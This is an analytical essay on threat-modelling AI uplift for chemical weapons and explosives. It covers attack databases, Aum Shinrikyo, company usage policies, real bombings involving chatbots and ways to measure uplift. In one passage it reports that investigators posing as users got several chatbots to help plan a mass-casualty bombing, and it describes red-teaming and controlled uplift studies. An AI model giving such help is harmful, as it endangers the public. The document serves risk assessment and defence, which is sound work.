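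The general purpose criterion, which tests intent, applies only to the chemicals. A munition or device counts as a weapon if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxicity, as India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions*. Hardly anyone has a good reason to own such a device, whereas many factories have legitimate uses for toxic chemicals.

### Why an AI policy can be stricter here

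An AI developer can use the same difference. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a general chemistry question intends harm, compared with one in 100 of those who ask how to turn a toxic chemical into a weapon. Refusing every general chemistry question would turn away 99,999 lawful users for each dangerous one, while refusing every weaponisation question would turn away only 99. These numbers are invented, but the real ones very probably differ in the same direction.

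The developer can therefore answer most general chemistry questions and refuse weaponisation requests by default. Some people have lawful reasons to ask, such as inspectors and researchers who study protection against chemical weapons, and the developer could give them access after checking who they are. A student who asks why the treaty bans empty munitions is asking about law, so the default refusal shouldn't apply.

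The weaponisation label also has to stay narrow. Many companies turn raw materials into finished products, and a developer that counted all such work as weaponisation would turn away far more lawful users.

There is little public evidence so far on how much AI helps at this stage. Gupta and colleagues asked non-specialists to write chemical and biological plans that included weaponisation, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans, which have no separate weaponisation stage. For now, the case for strictness rests more on how little it burdens lawful users than on proof that models provide uplift.

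### How the POICN database codes a case

Past cases also provide evidence about where attackers fail. Research on them long relied on a few famous examples, partly because there was no comprehensive database suited to statistical work. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced one, the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The database is a project of START, a terrorism research centre led by the University of Maryland. It covers ideologically motivated people and groups and generally leaves out purely criminal poisonings.

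Coders record how far each case went. The lowest category is the "proto-plot", where sources report possible groundwork for a plot, such as a terrorist group hiring a scientist with a relevant specialty, but no evidence of a plot itself. The higher categories are plots, attempts to acquire a material, and actual or attempted use.

They also grade the evidence, as Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman (2016) explain in *From Factors to Actors*. Coders rate each source separately for competence and objectivity, discard those that fail, and count how many of the rest are independent of each other. An event with a single source gets the lowest credibility level, and one with two independent sources usually gets the middle level. The highest level requires three independent sources, or two with opposing biases. Just over half of the events reached it. Researchers can then check whether a finding still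 holds without the weaker cases.

*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) classifies 88 events in the United States between 1990 and 2013. Of these, 35 were plots or failed attempts to acquire a material, six involved possession without an attack, and 47 were attacks. So 47 of the 53 cases that reached possession went on to an attack.

The figures show that many people who obtained something harmful used it somehow. Because the database counts any use as an attack and even a crude weapon as complete, these figures are little help in estimating how many could have made a weapon capable of mass casualties, which is what most AI thresholds are about. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) uses similarly cautious wording, reporting that most perpetrators in the chemical cases managed to get an agent and make a weapon "of some sort".

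### Plots that stop early

START's newer event database extends the record to 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 (52%) ended before anyone attempted an attack.

Many of these plots ended because police intervened, and a plot stopped early doesn't show whether its members could have finished. The 52% is therefore a poor measure of technical difficulty. In a 2024 talk summarised in START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, Binder said that police discovered a high proportion of plots through chance encounters, and relatively few through informants or undercover agents. He also thought that public reports understate the role of surveillance, since some searches that look routine probably followed a secret tip-off.

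The perpetrators themselves are known to have abandoned only 32 of the plots, and in at least 12 of those cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. Some may have found the chemistry too hard, while others may have preferred a conventional weapon. An AI system that made the unconventional option look easier could affect either group, so these 32 cases deserve more study than so few cases usually would.

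### What the base rates can support

The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845 through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear effects. Over 35 years, that is about eight attacks and 16 known deaths a year worldwide. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

Ackerman and Jacome wrote in 2018 that no non-state group had ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. That record is reassuring, but it doesn't firmly rule out a risk of about 1% per attack. If each of the 284 attacks had independently had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still have been about a 6% chance of seeing none.

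Most of those attackers weren't attempting anything on that scale, either. If only ten of them seriously tried, and each had a 25% chance of success, there would still be a 6% chance that all ten failed. The database is good evidence of how often small attacks happen, but it is a poor guide to how a rare, capable group would fare.

The averages also combine very different attackers. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups. Their record is a poor guide to what one person using a chatbot might achieve.

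Breiger and colleagues found a similar problem when they analysed 175 high-credibility events from 1998 to 2011. Overall, groups with an extremist religious ideology were less likely to possess a weapon rather than only pursue one. In one cluster of cases, all in South Asia and mostly late in the period, such groups were more likely to possess one. The researchers speculate that the authorities there monitored them less closely. A threat model that applied the overall result to these cases would have wrongly treated extremist religious ideology as a sign that a group was less likely to possess a weapon.

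### Who is missing from the record

The database uses only public sources, so it misses plots that governments keep secret and plans that people drop without telling anyone. Attacks are harder to hide. If another 600 plots had ended without becoming public, the share of all cases that reached an attack would be 24%, half the 48% in the database.

Openness varies between countries too. The United States accounts for 21% of the events. Its share is even higher for individual perpetrators, and Binder thinks the main reason for this is probably the relative transparency of its courts. Of the 24 events recorded in China, 22 come from the Chinese government's reports about a single group in 1998.

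Leaving out ordinary criminals may matter most. Binder's team has started a separate database of criminal cases, which so far lists 71 events, mainly from 2014 to 2023, that caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. A third database, of individual perpetrators since 1932, includes 12 people who acted alone and each killed five or more victims, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

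Those 12 suggest that a lack of expertise does not reliably protect the public from small poisonings. They also suggest that AI can add only a limited amount to harm of that kind, since people without specialist training were already causing it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement that Shoko Asahara founded in Japan in 1987, is the main example of a non-state group that put people, money and years into chemical and biological weapons. It pursued both in the early 1990s. The National Academies list 28 chemical incidents involving the group, 16 of which reached the point of use. According to Ackerman and Jacome, its biological experiments from 1990 to 1995 were unsuccessful.

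*25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives the casualties from Aum Shinrikyo's two best-known attacks. The first, in a residential area of Matsumoto in June 1994, killed eight people and injured 140. The second, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 and injured more than 5,800.

Counts of people injured in the Tokyo attack vary widely by source. PSIA's figure is the number of victims who received benefit payments under a relief law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites an estimate of 6,000 people who sought medical attention, while Ackerman and Jacome say only that the attack injured more than 1,000. START's injury total for all attacks worldwide over 35 years is at least 5,845, barely more than PSIA's figure for Tokyo alone, so START almost certainly used a lower count for Tokyo. Any average of injuries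 per attack depends on which count is used.

The authorities had warnings. In 1989, members of the group murdered a lawyer, his wife and their infant son while he was preparing a case against the group, but investigators didn't establish who was responsible until 1995. The Matsumoto attack came almost nine months before the one in Tokyo. Police treated a neighbour as a prime suspect, although he had survived the attack himself and it had left his wife in a coma.

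The movement was also unusually durable. Japan executed Asahara and 12 senior members in 2018, but the press article *25 years after Tokyo subway attack* reports that the successor groups still had about 1,650 members in Japan and assets of ¥1.3 billion (about $12 million) in 2019. Very few plotters have an organisation behind them that could survive the execution of its leaders, though these figures don't show how large or rich the group was in 1995.

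Aum wanted weapons of mass destruction. Its two best-known attacks killed 21 people, a small fraction of the number it hoped to kill. Yet Ackerman and Jacome count the Tokyo attack among the closest that any non-state group has come to using such a weapon.

### Two readings of the same record

On one reading, Aum's failure shows that the barriers are lasting. The group had followers, money, about five years and very little police interference, and it still fell far short. If that was not enough, a chatbot's advice probably won't be enough for a lone novice. An attacker also needs materials, premises, time and people who can work together in secret, none of which an AI system can supply by answering questions.

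The other reading is that these groups mainly lacked expertise, which AI could provide. Binder finds that violent non-state actors generally have little chemical or biological skill or experience. If so, the past record mostly describes unskilled people and could become a poor guide once such people have expert help. Ackerman and Jacome thought that a true weapon of mass destruction was out of reach for non-state groups in all but a few scenarios, but that changes in technology could alter this dramatically. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, similarly expect the potential for a catastrophic attack to persist and perhaps grow, but warn authorities not to exaggerate the threat.

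Aum fits the first reading somewhat better, because it was not a group of novices with no one to ask. But it is a single, unusual case, and a secretive movement built around one man's beliefs may have wasted resources that a more ordinary organisation would have used well. The other cases fit the second reading better because so many of the people involved had little skill, though that alone doesn't prove that a lack of skill was what stopped them.

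Both readings can also be right, but about different attacks. Small attacks evidently require little expertise, so AI may affect them mainly by changing how many people try. For mass-casualty attacks, lack of expertise may be one of several barriers, in which case removing it would help only the few groups that could already overcome the others.

### Evidence that would separate them

The reason each plot ended would be the most direct evidence of how much AI could matter. AI could matter a great deal if most plotters gave up because they didn't understand something, but it would matter much less if they couldn't get materials, fell out with each other or met a police officer by chance. Binder argues that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, and recommends more detailed case studies. Interviews with convicted plotters would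 help, though he warns that they would be expensive and raise serious ethical questions.

Researchers could also compare skilled and unskilled perpetrators who had similar resources. If the skilled ones got much further, that would support the second reading. The data are currently too sparse for this comparison, because START has no education data for 393 of the 541 individuals in its database. The other 148 are unlikely to be typical, since reporters have more reason to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

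New cases will provide evidence slowly. Nearly all recorded events happened before capable chatbots were widely available, and only a few now occur each year. If attacks average four a year, chance alone will produce six or more in about one year in five, so even a 50% increase due to AI could go unnoticed for some time. Investigators could learn more from each case by recording whether the plotters used an AI system, what they asked it, and whether the answers solved a problem that had stopped them.

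## Why explosives need a model of their own

START's database of unconventional attacks gains only a few cases a year. Bombings are much more common, making up nearly half of the attacks since 1970 in START's separate Global Terrorism Database, or well over a thousand a year worldwide. Many happened during wars and insurgencies, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in a peaceful city.

Larger numbers make a change easier to see. If a country has 400 bombings in a typical year, chance alone will usually move the total by about 20 either way, so a 50% rise would be obvious. Analysts would still struggle to attribute the rise to AI, because wars and political movements can change the number of bombings far more than chance does.

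The typical bombing also does much less damage than the catastrophes AI companies write about. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, one of the deadliest attacks in American history, killed 168 people. Even that falls short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Explosives and chemical weapons also fall under different agencies. The OPCW implements a treaty on chemical weapons, but explosives have no equivalent, partly because armies, mines and quarries use them lawfully. In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives regulates commercial explosives, while the FBI and local police investigate bombings. In the EU, reports of suspicious precursor purchases go mostly to police. An AI developer who wants to understand real bombers therefore has to approach many police forces and bomb disposal units, and much of what they know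 is confidential.

The chairman of the US House Homeland Security Committee's counterterrorism subcommittee asked for a comprehensive review of how violent extremists use new technologies, according to the committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). His concerns included propaganda and online radicalisation, which could lead more people to attempt bombings even if no chatbot ever explains how to build a bomb.

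### How a catastrophe threshold misses bombings

Suppose 500 bombings a year kill an average of two people each, and AI increases the number of bombings by a tenth. That would mean 100 more deaths a year. A company that asks only whether its model could help someone kill thousands of people in one attack would never count these deaths.

A threshold for explosives could instead be based on the extra harm expected from all attacks in a year. The calculation that Anterola and colleagues use already allows for this. The company would then have to estimate how many more people attempt attacks because of AI and how much AI helps each attacker.

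Information about explosives is old and widely available, so a chatbot that repeats it may add little to what a search engine provides. The chatbot could mainly change the number of attempts, which a test of the technical quality of its answers would not measure.

### What the companies prohibit

AI companies' rules about explosives are mostly in their usage policies, which list what customers may not do. Before August 2025, Anthropic's policy already prohibited using its chatbot Claude to make weapons and explosives designed to hurt people. A new version, published that month and in force from September 15, also named high-yield explosives alongside biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the post announcing the new version, didn't mention this addition, which The Verge found by comparing the two texts and reported in *Anthropic has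 new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* (2025).

The clause, which the policy archive ConductAtlas preserved in *Anthropic Usage Policy*, forbade users to "synthesize, or otherwise develop, high-yield explosives". It didn't specify what counted as high-yield. A reader could take it not to cover a small homemade bomb, but the policy's general ban on harmful explosives had no minimum size. The term "high-yield" therefore probably made little difference to what users were allowed to do. It may have mattered more inside the company, for marking which requests deserved the strongest safeguards.

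Anthropic has since dropped the term from its policy. It announced another revision on October 8, 2026, effective November 12, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). The current *Usage Policy* refers to "explosive or improvised explosive devices" and covers acquiring and deploying them as well as making them. This wording fits ordinary bombings much better because nobody has to decide whether a device is powerful enough to count.

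The same revision explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic attributed the wider weapons ban to repeated attempts to use Claude for weapons software. That reason explains the software additions better than it explains the new wording on explosives.

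OpenAI's shorter rule, in the version of its *Usage policies* (2026) in force since November 20, prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". It covers a bomb of any size twice, as a conventional weapon and under the E in CBRNE, which stands for explosives.

These policies put duties on users, while the catastrophic-risk frameworks apply to the companies. A company often publishes whether a model has reached a threshold in its framework, but none of the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have set covers explosives. The public can therefore learn that a company forbids help with bombs without learning how much help its model would give.

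A rule against a use doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes a test in which federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a mass-casualty bombing.

Stricter refusals would hinder people who work with explosives lawfully. Anthropic's policy doesn't exclude any industry outright. It mentions programmes through which cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards, but none for mining or demolition. A blasting engineer whose safety question triggers a filter may therefore have no obvious way to show that the question is legitimate.

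### Whether pandemic tests can stand in for the rest

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They accept that companies should worry about pandemics, but they think this focus leaves states, terrorist groups and other weapons, including explosives, under-examined.

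The main technical argument for separate threat models is that tests of pandemic risk are a poor proxy for other threats. Making an improvised explosive, a chemical weapon or a biological agent that doesn't spread involves different steps from making a contagious virus, so each needs its own tests. This is hard to dispute, because if the steps differ, the points where attackers usually fail probably differ too, and testing whether an AI helps with one obstacle doesn't show whether it helps with another.

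Biology scores can also understate the risk from explosives. Engineering a virus takes much more advanced science than most bombings do, so a model could become useful to a bomber years before it reached a biology threshold. During those years, the company would report that the model was below the level of concern. A sharp rise in biology scores would still be a good reason to run an explosives test, but the company couldn't predict the result from those scores.

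Hersman and Nelson also complain that some companies report whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They don't name or count these companies, so the extent of the gap is unclear. It seems wider for explosives than for chemistry, because Gupta and colleagues, who included Amazon staff, published a study that covered chemical plans but had no explosives category.

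They also argue, more speculatively, that smaller attacks may come before larger ones. Someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and a system designed to "only flash red for the apocalypse" would miss the signs. There is limited historical evidence for this. Aum Shinrikyo pursued both chemical and biological weapons, but some plotters in START's database switched from an unconventional plan to a conventional one. Companies have good enough reason to detect someone planning a bombing whether or not that person would ever turn to biological weapons.

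As a remedy, they propose a partnership in which people with security clearances combine government intelligence with the companies' data. This would be particularly useful for explosives, because police have far more cases to learn from than anyone studying chemical or biological attacks.

#### The case for putting pandemics first

The obvious objection to modeling explosives separately is that the few people who understand both weapons and AI evaluation should work on the worst harms. Testing for explosives takes time they could spend on pathogens. OpenAI already prioritizes biological tests for this reason.

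The reply is stronger than it may seem just after reading about a bombing. In the example above, AI caused 100 extra deaths a year through additional bombings. It would add the same expected number of deaths if it raised the annual probability of a pandemic that killed ten million people by only one in 100,000. An increase of one in 10,000 would add ten times as many expected deaths. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, but assuming they are zero would be reckless.

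Even so, the calculation doesn't justify ignoring explosives. The value of another month of work depends on how much the company would learn and whether it would change anything as a result. A tenth study of AI help with pathogens may add little to the first nine, while a first careful study of explosives could reveal a problem that a new filter would reduce within weeks. The best division of effort probably gives most of it to pandemics but leaves enough to test explosives separately whenever a company releases a much more capable model.

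A company also doesn't have to complete a full evaluation before adding safeguards. As with weaponisation questions, it can refuse explicit requests for help with a bombing without much inconvenience to lawful users.

### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

This concern stopped being hypothetical in 2025, when American police investigated two cases. In the first, on New Year's Day, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer", according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. McMahill thought it was the first case in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device, as Tucker reported in *Green Beret who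 exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI*.

On May 17, a bombing outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. The following month, the FBI said in a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

Both statements are good evidence that the men used AI, but neither establishes uplift. To establish it, investigators would have to know what each man already understood, what he could have found without a chatbot, and whether the answers changed what he did. A Special Forces soldier may already have had relevant training. The answers may also have been wrong and made an attack less effective.

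After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given publicly available online information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities, according to Scripps News' *Investigators soldier used AI to plan Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion*. This weakens the case for uplift but doesn't rule it out. Public information can take a long time to find and understand, and a chatbot that gathers it in minutes might keep an impatient person from giving up. OpenAI also had an interest in playing down its product's role.

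McMahill's "game changer" may describe the investigation better than the bomb. A chat history can show police what someone was planning and when, in more detail than most suspects would volunteer. It could also provide a warning beforehand if the company running the chatbot noticed. McMahill said he didn't believe any agency could flag such prompts, but the company can look for them. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it acts when it detects people who may be planning violence, which can include cutting off their access.

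*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) reports that researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI since the start of 2025. The figure covers violent plots in general, so it doesn't show how many involved explosives.

Some of these cases would have occurred even if AI never helped anybody. Suppose there are 30 plots in a period when a third of adults use chatbots for everyday research. If plotters behave like everyone else, about ten will involve a chatbot. As more people use chatbots, that number will rise even if attacks become no more frequent or deadly. A count like ICCT's is most useful for choosing which cases to study closely.

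ICCT also describes research at Cambridge University that comes closer to evidence of uplift. Militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told interviewers that they used chatbots "a lot" and that they did so to improve their operations, including their explosive devices. Their experience of real attacks gives their opinion some weight, but they may exaggerate, and the interviews can't show how they would have done without AI. The interviews do suggest that an explosives model built only around a lone beginner would overlook organised groups that already know how to carry out attacks.

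### Conventional weapons and skilled users

Anthropic has found skilled users of this kind on its own service. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases involving conventional weapons, a category that includes missiles, bombs and armed drones. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

In four of the six cases, people used Claude to develop or design weapons systems, mainly by writing software. Of the other two, one involved buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, and the other involved collecting public information about a foreign weapon and its suppliers. None of the cases was a plot by a lone novice to make a homemade bomb.

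The four development groups already had expertise and access to hardware. Claude mainly gave them engineering labour, and they could have done much of the work themselves, but more slowly or with more staff. A threat model that covers only AI's ability to replace missing knowledge would leave out this kind of uplift. Anthropic reports no evidence that the group in Yemen fielded an operational device, so the benefit in that case may have been small so far.

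Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It also shared information with governments and other companies where appropriate. A banned person can still try to open another account or use another company's model, but sharing information makes the second option harder. Anthropic also launched new classifiers to detect and block requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development.

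The procurement case was especially hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work. A filter that checks one request at a time can't connect them, just as a shopkeeper can't see what a customer buys elsewhere.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and describes them as untypical of misuse, so they can't show how often such misuse occurs or whether professionals outnumber amateurs. They come from the company's own investigations, and outsiders can't check most of the details. They are mainly useful as evidence that organised weapons work with commercial AI happens at all, which supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint about the focus on individuals.

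Anthropic has begun to test for some of this, with evaluations of conventional weapons development and of finding targets from fragments of intelligence. It reports that its models are making consistent progress on both. These evaluations cover a gap in the published thresholds, but the examples Anthropic gives concern drones and locating people. Such tests wouldn't measure whether a model helps a would-be bomber more than a search engine would.

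### Hiring specialists

Companies need people who can design such tests and judge the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic was recruiting a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" (Semafor, *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse*, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, the company asked for at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives and knowledge of radiological devices, and offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year.

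Semafor wrote that OpenAI had advertised a similar job, but The Jerusalem Post describes it as research on biological and chemical risks and doesn't mention explosives. The two advertisements are therefore better evidence that companies want chemical expertise than that the whole industry is building expertise in explosives.

Combining chemicals and explosives in one job makes some practical sense, because both fields involve hazardous materials and controls on precursors. But one person may then have to cover subjects that governments divide among several agencies. A career specialist in protection against toxic chemicals may know little about how bombers behave, and Anthropic's "and/or" wording would allow it to hire that person.

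The Jerusalem Post reports critics' warnings that specialists' efforts to stop models from revealing sensitive information may expose the models to more weapons data during training and testing. The risk depends on how the company uses this material. If specialists use it only to grade answers, and the company keeps it out of training data, the model learns nothing from it. A company that trains a model to recognise dangerous requests has to be more careful, and may do better to put that knowledge in a separate classifier that blocks answers without being able to write them.

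## How chemical uplift is measured

Specialists test AI models for chemical risks in three main ways. They set the model an exam, ask experts to probe it for dangerous help (red-teaming), or run a controlled study in which some people have the model and others don't. An exam shows what the model knows, and red-teaming shows what a skilled user can get out of it. Only a controlled study can measure uplift, because it also shows what people achieve without the model.

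### Question sets

The best-known public exam is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The conference version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 408 of them on chemistry.

WMDP bases its questions on a threat model. For chemistry, the threat model runs from procuring materials to deploying a weapon, and it covers explosives as well as toxic chemicals. WMDP is one of the few public tests that cover explosives, but its single chemistry score combines the two subjects, so readers can't tell which one an AI model is better at.

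The questions ask about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous facts or is closely related to them, and avoid those facts themselves. Two additional experts checked each chemistry and biology question for sensitive content. To find out whether these milder questions were a fair substitute, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the biology questions are a fair substitute, but it doesn't show that the chemistry questions are too.

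A low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues point out that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps.

Developers still use the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, gives chemistry scores for Beam and a group of other open models. The scores range from 58.6% to 78.2%, with Beam at 62.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so these figures overstate the models' knowledge. If a model guesses on every question it can't answer, a score of 62.4% means it could answer about half the questions without guessing, and 78.2% means it could answer about 71%. Small differences between scores mean little, because a different set of 408 similar questions could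 easily have moved any one score by four or five percentage points.

Reflection AI's software checked which of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability, without asking the model to write anything. This is a sensible way to measure knowledge, since refusals can't lower the score. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure whether the model would help a person who asked.

Even a perfect score wouldn't establish uplift, because no person takes part in the test. The test also weights every question equally, so a model could gain ten points by learning facts any attacker could look up, but only one by learning something that removes a bottleneck.

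Automated tests that go beyond multiple choice are better, but they can still mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model did about as well as the company's stronger Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave both models a 24-hour project to produce 30 protein designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to settle much, but a person relying on these models would have noticed a large difference that the test scores did not reflect.

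### Expert red-teaming

A good red-teamer can follow up a vague answer and recognise when a model's output goes beyond what textbooks contain. Experts can also cover topics too sensitive to include in a public test. If an expert gets seriously dangerous help from a model, the developer knows the problem exists and can start fixing it without waiting for statistics.

An expert red-teamer may get more out of a model than a novice would, because the expert knows what to ask and can spot mistakes. The expert may also underrate the model's help, since an explanation that seems obvious to a chemist could be what a novice was missing. Without a comparison group, red-teaming also can't show what the novice would have managed with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider it useful for discovering failures but a weak basis for claims about uplift across a population.

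The number of experts matters too. In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. They agreed, but thought the conclusion relied too heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten people, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders access to a similar version of the model to study some other risks.

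Concern about small expert panels is reasonable. If one chemical weapons expert in four would discover a particular problem, a panel of three would miss it 42% of the time and a panel of ten would miss it 6% of the time. The larger panel helps that much only if its members work independently, because ten people who follow the same script may all overlook the same thing.

### How Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested people

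Controlled studies avoid some of these problems by comparing many people under similar conditions. The Amazon and Nemesys study by Gupta and colleagues is the largest of the 11 human studies they list from 2023 to 2026, and one of only two that cover chemistry. The other tested 30 experts on a mix of weapon types and found no significant uplift.

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. After checking each person's background by hand, they had 527 "red teams" across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper also refers to 527 participants, so each team seems to have been one person. The groups in its results table add up to 531, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

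For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but they couldn't have completed a major or minor in it. The study therefore can't show how much the model would help a trained chemist, who may be the more serious attacker.

Each participant received a fictional attacker with a fixed weapon, target and budget, and wrote a plan for the remaining stages. The researchers split the participants into three groups and tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with AI models.

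| Group | Chemical teams | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the AI model |
| Control | 47 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment | 45 | Wrote a plan with the AI model | Did not take part |

This design let the researchers measure two kinds of help separately. To measure help in creating a plan, which the paper calls generative uplift, they compared the treatment group's 45 plans with the 92 that the other groups wrote on the first day. To measure help in revising a plan, or revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

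A model could be good at helping someone start from nothing and poor at helping someone improve a draft, or the reverse. Someone starting from nothing may not know what to ask, while someone with a draft can see the gaps and ask about them. In at least one of the four fields, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one would have been misleading.

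The comparison for creating plans is more trustworthy than the one for revising them, because everyone had six hours and the main difference was the tool. In the revision comparison, people got both the model and another four hours. No group revised its plans without the model, so the study can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a night's sleep and extra time, which would improve most documents. A fourth group that revised its plans with a search engine on the second day would have made this possible.

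### How the experts scored the plans

At least two technical experts and two operational experts rated every plan. The technical experts judged the science, including its accuracy, completeness and the chance that each stage would succeed. The operational experts, who came from fields such as terrorism research, intelligence or policing, judged the non-scientific side, including whether the authorities would stop the attacker. When two scores were too far apart, another expert joined the assessment.

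The paper gives a total of 67 experts but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which add up to 78. The radiological and nuclear panels, with 11 members each, probably consisted largely of the same people. Counting those 11 once gives 67.

Twelve technical experts rated the 182 chemistry plans, including the revised versions. Each plan received two ratings, so each expert would have rated about 30 plans on average. None of the experts knew whether a participant had used the model, and staff removed any remarks that would have revealed this. Some experts may still have guessed from the writing style, since many people think they can recognise a chatbot's prose.

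Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. An improvement on a measure had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and amount to at least 10% of the scale (ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%). The model had to meet both criteria for creating plans and again for revising them.

Requiring statistical significance guards against chance results, and requiring a minimum gain keeps a trivial difference in a large study from counting as uplift. But the rule makes uplift hard to confirm. A model that helped people a great deal with revision and not at all with creation would not meet it, even though a real attacker could write a first draft without AI.

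### The chemical result

The researchers found no technical uplift for chemical plans. Operationally, revised plans improved by almost enough to count as material uplift, but plans that people created with the model did not show the same gain. The study therefore did not confirm material uplift for chemical weapons.

The ratings of plans made with the model show the same split. Technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 12% for plans that people created with the model and 11% for plans they revised with it. Operational experts put it at 17% and 28%. The model seems to have helped people improve the practical side of a draft more than its chemistry. But people had spent ten hours on the revised plans and only six on the others, which might explain much of the difference.

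"No confirmed uplift" is also weaker than "no uplift". In an invented example, scores on a 100-point measure typically vary by about 20 points from person to person, and the researchers have to correct for 20 comparisons. With 45 people in one group and 92 in the other, a gain would need to reach about 11 points to count as significant. If a model truly raised scores by 10 points, the study would find a significant gain only about 40% of the time. A study of this size could therefore miss an effect that its own rule treats as important.

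The researchers also compared the experts' estimates with the historical record to judge whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous, but this measure deserves less weight. They counted 387 chemical plots in the POICN database in which somebody apparently intended to release an agent. Of these, 214 (55%) led to use, and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 11% chance of delivery, well below the historical 55%, and an average 11% chance of mass casualties, well above the historical 3%.

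Taken literally, those estimates imply that almost every plan that delivered the weapon would also cause mass casualties. Only about one in 20 of the historical uses did. A higher share would make sense because the exercise called for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, but a share near 100% suggests that the experts had trouble estimating how often attacks go wrong after release. The 11% is therefore unreliable as a forecast.

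Nobody carried out the plans, and doing so would have been unethical. The experts judged only documents, and a participant can write convincingly about a task they would fail at in a laboratory. The result also concerns one unnamed model before its release, so it can't show what later models or other companies' models would do.

### Why expert-level answers may not help

Experts rated 69% of the chemical material from people with access to the model as equivalent to expert teaching or better, far above the study's threshold of 10%. This is compatible with the finding of no technical uplift, because the experts were rating the quality of the instruction. Uplift depends on whether people with that instruction wrote better plans than people with a search engine.

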